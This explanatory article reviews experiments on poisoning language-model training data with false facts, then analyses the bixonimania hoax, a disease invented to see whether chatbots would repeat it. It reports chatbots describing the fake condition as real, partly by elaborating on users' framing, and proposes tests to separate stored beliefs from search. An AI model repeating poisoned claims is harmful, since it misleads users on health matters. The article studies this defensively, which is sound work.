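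In Russian, the models gave the true answers less often as training went on, as they did in English, but they more often gave neither answer instead of the false one. This differs from *Believe It or Not*, where models trained on English documents gave the false answers in Russian too. Those models were much larger and were trained on more varied documents, which may explain the difference.

The researchers gave some models their own false answer and asked them to explain it, and they did. One model's explanation was that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. This is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because the prompt presented the false answer as correct and a cooperative model might defend it without believing it.

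The paper also reports that false text damaged common-sense reasoning, but a control experiment doesn't support this for the 3B models. Their scores on a common-sense test fell from 0.529 to between 0.367 and 0.408, but a model with the same amount of training on text without falsehoods lost about as much. The 7B models lost more, but the control experiment did not include a model of that size. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on a false capital scored 4.39 points lower than before on a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.31 points lower than its matched control.

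### Concentrated training and the whole web

False text about a few claims took up far more of the training in these experiments than it would in ordinary pretraining. The training text in *Layer of Truth* contained only statements of the 52 facts, each stated about 900 times. In the capital experiments with the two smallest Qwen models, the false statements made up about 35% of the text at 1,000 statements per country. The bushfire posts made up only 1.76%, but even this is a very large share by the standards of the web. A training set of one trillion tokens would need about 390 million posts of the same length to match it.

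A model can fail to learn facts that make up too small a share of its training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* mixed invented biographies with educational web pages in varying proportions. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model had learned almost none of the biographies even after training on each about 3,000 times.

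The paper explains this by limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by storing whatever helps it predict the most text, so a rarely used fact may not be worth the space. According to this theory, a fact has to exceed a threshold frequency f that falls as the model's capacity M grows:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1),

where α describes how quickly larger models improve at predicting ordinary web text. In an experiment with invented people, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that appeared about 14 times less often. Tests of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 on real facts showed the same general trend, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears.

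Dilution therefore gives less protection as models grow. The threshold of about 30% doesn't apply to current models, because it comes from a model with only 70 million parameters that had to learn about 320,000 people. BLOOM answered a quarter of questions correctly when about ten of its training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. The experiments also taught models new facts, whereas a false claim about France's capital contradicts a truth that appears many times in the training data.

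The concentrated experiments are a better guide to later stages of training, when developers update a model on a much smaller collection of text. If that collection consisted of local news and social media posts from one fire season, a false story could easily make up a noticeable share of it. It is also uncertain how much text from the open web reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that researchers need to measure whether malicious text survives the collection and filtering of web pages instead of assuming that it does.

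## An invented disease: bixonimania and the difference between storing a claim and reading it

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on a particular web page. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried to get around this by inventing an eye condition, bixonimania, and describing it on a few web pages. Any chatbot that later described the condition had presumably got it from her. Several did, probably because they read her pages through web search or, in some cases, elaborated on what the user had asked. Some commentators took the answers as proof that models absorb fake papers during training, but the dates make that very unlikely for the best-known answers.

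### The blog posts and the preprints

In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had been teaching students, mostly in medicine or psychology, where language models get their data. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007. She wanted an example that students could trace from a passing mention online to a chatbot's answer. She invented a researcher and a university to make the claim look credible, and she also mentioned the condition in blogs. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026), she chose the name so that any doctor would recognize the condition as fake, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that nobody would use for an eye condition.

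Bixonimania appeared first in two posts on the blogging site Medium, then in two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in April and May. The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024). It described a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about one person in 90,000, and claimed that software could detect it in photographs with 92% accuracy. The May preprint, *Bixonimania*, appeared under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024). It described a trial in which 50 people spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp. After four weeks, the color around their eyes was supposedly 15% more intense.

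None of these authors exists, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* states in its results section that "this entire paper is made up". It credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding the work and thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The trial in *Bixonimania* recruited "fifty made-up individuals".

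Other clues require some background knowledge. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red. The May preprint mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. The detection software also looks much less impressive after a short calculation. It supposedly recognized 94% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. If one person in 90,000 has the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

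(0.94 × 1/90,000) / (0.94 × 1/90,000 + 0.10 × 89,999/90,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 9,600.

The plain admissions are all in the body of the preprints. Apart from a joke about a "BS" design in the May title, the clues in the titles and abstracts are more technical. A search tool that passes only the abstract to a chatbot would therefore include the claim but leave out the plain admissions.

### A citation in a medical journal

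Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) published a study of dark circles under the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in the journal *Cureus* in November. They examined 250 patients at a hospital in India and found that those with more severe discoloration spent more time looking at screens (6.6 hours in severe cases, 3.1 in mild ones). In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the May preprint.

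The invented disease fitted what Banchhor and colleagues had found, which may be why nobody checked it. It also changed slightly. The preprints described pink eyelids, but the condition they studied turns the skin brown. Osmanovic Thunström sees the citation as a sign that researchers no longer read their sources. She also believes it made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it.

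By then, a reader could find blog posts, preprints and a journal article mentioning bixonimania. The April preprint cited one of the blog posts, attributing it to a "Bixonimania Research Foundation". But every mention originated with one person, so their agreement was no stronger as evidence than agreement between a fan site and its copies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
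| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a real condition |
| 15 April 2024 | The preprint server receives the April preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The April preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The May preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes the study that cites the May preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the study |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes a news feature about the hoax |
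| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the May preprint |

### What the chatbots could have known

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the chatbots' answers from April 2024, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's *Nature* feature. According to To Vima, Copilot replied on 13 April that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Neither preprint had reached the server by then, so their professional format can't have misled Copilot. At most, it could have used the blog posts or other scattered mentions, the oldest of which was probably about four weeks old.

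Copilot is very unlikely to have stored the claim in its weights, because developers normally need months to train, test and release a model. It was part of the Bing search engine and could have looked the word up, but it may not have needed to, because the quoted sentence requires no information about bixonimania. "Indeed" suggests that the user had already called bixonimania a condition, and "relatively rare" is a safe guess about a disease the chatbot has never encountered. A chatbot may be overconfident about an unfamiliar disease, as Zucchet and colleagues' models were about unfamiliar people.

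Google's Gemini gave a more informative answer, attributing bixonimania to excessive exposure to blue light and recommending seeing an ophthalmologist. The name doesn't suggest light or eyes, so these details must have come from a page or from the user. Smithsonian magazine notes that some answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, while others responded to questions about eyelid discoloration from blue light. Gemini could have repeated the name and the details without any other source if the user mentioned both. If the user described only the discoloration, Gemini must have got the name elsewhere, probably from a search.

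ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania. This is hard to interpret without the full conversation, because a user who asks "Could this be bixonimania?" has already supplied the name. AI Central's *Bixonimania* also lists Perplexity among the chatbots that presented the disease as real, but Perplexity is built around web search, so its answers are very weak evidence of what a model has stored.

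Osmanovic Thunström's own test, as she described it to Scientific American, did not name the disease. She told a chatbot that her eyelids were red or pink, and ruled out its first suggestions, conjunctivitis and allergies. When it asked about screens, she said that she spent a lot of time at one and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. After several other suggestions, including hyperpigmentation, it suggested bixonimania. This is better evidence that her text had reached the model, because a chatbot is extremely unlikely to invent the same word. But it doesn't show whether the model had learned the text in training or found it through a search, since by the end of the conversation a search for eyelids, blue light and pigmentation would have had few better matches than her preprints.

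She also recalls that chatbots picked up the blog posts "immediately". She takes this as a sign that nobody had filtered the training data, but search explains that speed much more easily. She does mention that chatbots connect to the internet and take in new information as it appears. AI Central goes further, claiming that training pipelines took in the preprints alongside real medical literature. That may have happened later, but the answers from April 2024 are not evidence that it did.

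A model released in 2025 could have trained on the preprints and the *Cureus* study. It is less clear whether it would have learned much from so few. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a false fact. But no page contradicted the claim before the hoax became known, and the name had no other meaning that could interfere. Larger models also learn rarer facts. So some models may have stored the claim, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it.

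### Separating memory from search

A chatbot could describe bixonimania by recalling a description, reading one during the conversation, or improvising one from the question. The following tests would help distinguish these explanations. In each test, the user asks what the word means and gives no hints.

| Test | If the model stored the claim | If it read the claim | If it improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
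| Turn off web search | It still describes pink eyelids and blue light | It loses these details | It gives a plausible description with other details |
| Turn off search and use a model whose training text ends before March 2024 | It loses these details | It loses these details | It answers much as a newer model does |
| Leave search on but block every page that mentions the word | It still describes pink eyelids and blue light | It loses these details | Its answer hardly changes |
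| Turn off search and ask about similar names that nobody has published | It has nothing to recall | It has nothing to read | It describes these diseases just as confidently |

Repeating each question would also help, since made-up details should vary between attempts. If, with search off, a model mentioned eyelids in 60 of 100 answers about bixonimania but in only two of 100 about other invented names ending in "-mania", we could be fairly confident that it had stored something from the hoax. If it mentioned them in only two of 100 answers in both cases, that would mean it had no usable memory of the hoax, even if its answers were fluent.

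Details could also show which document a model had used. Only the April preprint gives a rate of one in 90,000 and recommends two weeks of blue-light glasses, and only the May preprint describes the lamp trial. A model that had learned about the disease from *Cureus* would be more likely to describe it as a kind of dark circle. Models often fail to recall facts they have stored, so researchers could offer a choice of several rates and check whether the model assigns one in 90,000 a higher probability than an otherwise similar model trained before the hoax does.

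The most convincing experiment would use an open model. Researchers could train one copy on text that included the hoax and another on the same text with the hoax replaced by unrelated medical pages of the same length, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the bushfire posts. Any consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the hoax. Testing a current commercial chatbot would be less useful, because a model trained after April 2026 may have learned about bixonimania from the news coverage.

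The distinction also affects what developers need to fix. If a chatbot read the claim on a web page, they can remove that page from its search results or train it to judge pages better. If the claim is stored in the weights, blocking the page won't remove it, and the chatbot could suggest the disease even without searching.

### Recognizing a bad source and discounting it

A chatbot that reads the May preprint has to recognize that the preprint is a poor source and then let that judgment affect its answer. Bayes' rule makes the difference between these two steps clearer.

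Suppose that 95% of the diseases users ask about are real, and that a model trained on most of the medical literature fails to recognize 2% of real diseases and all fake ones (the numbers are invented). A user asks about bixonimania, which the model has never encountered. The probability that the disease is real is then

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.28.

The model should therefore treat the disease's existence as doubtful before it searches. A disease that affects one person in 90,000 would have about 90,000 sufferers worldwide, so doctors would probably have written about it before 2024.

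The model then finds a paper about the disease. If such a paper is 20 times more likely to exist when the disease is real, the probability rises to about 0.88. If the source would publish the same paper either way, this likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at 0.28. A model can recognize a bad source, by judging that the ratio is close to one, and still fail to discount it by leaving the probability where it was. For example, it might correctly identify the preprint as a hoax when asked but still suggest bixonimania to someone with pink eyelids.

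To find out which step fails, researchers could put the May preprint in the prompt and ask separately whether the paper is genuine research and what might cause pink eyelids in a patient who works long days at a screen. They could repeat both questions with only the abstract, and with a version of the full text that omits the admissions. If a model fails only with the abstract, the problem is what its search tool passes on. A model that calls the full text a joke and still diagnoses bixonimania is giving too little weight to its own judgment of the paper.

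Other work suggests that this second problem is real. The Learn2Discern benchmark tests for it in models that can see their sources. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in training, where models came to believe much of the content of documents they could identify as untrustworthy.

False claims may be harder for models to discount when they are formally written. According to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School pointed to studies in which models were more likely to elaborate on false information when it looked like formal medical writing. To Vima reports that he contrasted such writing with social media posts. Li and colleagues found a similar preference for formal prose, but in the text models learn from, whereas Omar's observation concerns text they are given. Formal writing can't fully explain bixonimania,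 however, because Copilot accepted the disease when only informal mentions of it were online.

Rejecting everything in a bad source can also be a mistake. Pink eyelids are a real symptom, and the April preprint correctly names conjunctivitis as another explanation for them. A chatbot can accept that statement based on what it has learned about conjunctivitis elsewhere, without counting the fake paper as evidence.

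### After the hoax became public

*Cureus* retracted the study after *Nature* contacted the journal, according to AI Central. The preprint server then withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, with a notice that its content was fabricated and "does not represent valid scientific research". Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the story appeared. Qazinform reports that OpenAI described its current models as safer and more accurate on health than earlier ones, and that Google attributed the earlier answers to older models.

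Both replies may be true, but a corrected answer doesn't show that a model has lost a false belief. A chatbot with web search can now find dozens of articles about the hoax. If its weights also contained the original claim, the articles might override it only while they were in the prompt. To check, researchers would again have to turn off search, preferably with a model whose training ended before the news broke.

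Retraction has the same limitation. It changes the official page, and a search tool can find the notice the same day. It doesn't change saved copies of the paper or models that have already trained on it. A later model might therefore train on both the original and the notice without connecting them. A stored claim also doesn't necessarily fade once its source has disappeared, as Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals showed.

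It is also unclear how much of a retracted paper a model should discard. The sentence about bixonimania was a small part of the *Cureus* study, and removing it would not have changed the measurements of the 250 patients. Citing an invented disease is a reason to trust the researchers' reading of the literature less, but it doesn't show that their screen-time figures are wrong. The choice is easier for the preprints, because all their data are invented.

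False claims about an invented disease are harder to correct because no true account of the disease can replace them. In the experiments on Ed Sheeran's supposed gold medal, telling models who had really won worked better than denying the false claim. Articles that deny bixonimania exists but repeat its symptoms could strengthen the association between the name and pink eyelids. It would probably help more to give models something true to associate with the name, such as the fact that a researcher in Gothenburg made it up in 2024.

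The coverage has introduced its own errors. AI Central describes a widely shared thread from May 2026 claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The number was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health every day. As with the 183 people in the bushfire posts, a real figure became part of a false story. A model trained on the thread could learn that bixonimania is a hoax and still acquire a false belief about it.
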